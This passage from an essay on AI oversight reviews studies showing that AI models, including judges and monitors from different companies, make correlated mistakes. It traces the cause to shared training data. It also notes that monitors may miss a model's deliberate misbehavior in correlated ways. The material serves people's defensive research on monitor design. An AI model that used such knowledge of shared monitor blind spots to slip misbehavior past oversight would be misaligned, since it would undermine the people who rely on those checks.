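For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was 72.0 percent accurate, barely better than the best single model's 71.8 percent.

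People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the models' errors are debatable. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that check product data for online shops. Correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

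### Similar mistakes from different companies

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the same anti-missile specification to five coding agent systems, which used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

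Most of the faulty programs misjudged whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one, which is centered midway between the outer two points. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake. Voting still helped, as it had in 1986. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

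A wider study suggests that this was not limited to one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models attempt 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When the same model wrote all five programs, that share was only 24 percent. The failures were most alike on unusual inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed. This is a concern for monitoring because the behavior that monitors most need to catch may also be unusual.

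Similar errors can also make one model a poor judge of another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether the answers of 39 models were correct. To compare any two models, the researchers measured how much more often the models agreed than their accuracy would predict. They adjusted for accuracy because two models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if their errors are independent.

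The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was considerably more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

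Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion about capable models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The study also explains that a model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

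*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even higher figures. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlation between each pair's errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. These figures probably overstate the similarity, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who answered "30 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no knowledge or reasoning.

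Some evidence is more encouraging. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three models looked for errors that researchers had inserted into written reasoning, and they mostly missed different ones. Together they might have caught more than 98 percent of the inserted errors, though one of the three also wrongly flagged almost 30 percent of sound examples. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested five methods for judging whether an agent had completed a task on a phone. In cases where at least four of the five methods failed, those built on a GPT model were usually too strict, and those built on a Qwen model were nearly always too lenient. Monitors may therefore make more varied errors if they use different underlying models than if they use different methods.

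These studies measure ordinary mistakes in coding, forecasting and judging answers. None measures how often monitors miss a model's deliberate misbehavior, and those misses could be more or less correlated than ordinary mistakes.

### A common source instead of a connection

The most likely cause of the similarity is that developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), some errors arise from fitting a model to the patterns in text. We would expect two companies' models to share some of these errors if their training text overlaps. Spiro also suggests that training on human feedback pushes models toward similar habits, and that similar architectures contribute. Goel and colleagues found that the trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture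 might not be enough to reverse it.

Nobody has cleanly separated these causes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. Shared training was one possible reason, but the judges might also have read the instructions too literally, and the human graders sometimes disagreed with each other. Some problems are also hard in a way that misleads everyone, as the students' geometry mistakes show.

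Organizational ties appear to matter much less. After accounting for the models' accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. Even this effect need not come from communication, since models from one company often share data and code. Some pairs from different companies were also extremely similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

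The mirroring hypothesis cannot explain this pattern. In the 1986 experiment, no program depended on another, and the students were told not to discuss their work. If we drew the two matrices from the Alice, Bob and Carol example for these 27 programs, both would be empty except for the diagonal, so the mirroring would be perfect. The programs still failed together because they shared a source of error. Mirroring concerns dependencies among parts, so it does not predict that their errors will be independent.

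Communication between the teams could even make their mistakes less alike. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers study how components might fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than leaving diversity to chance. A safety team that knows which data and base model the capability team used can deliberately choose different ones for its monitor, then test both systems on the same cases.
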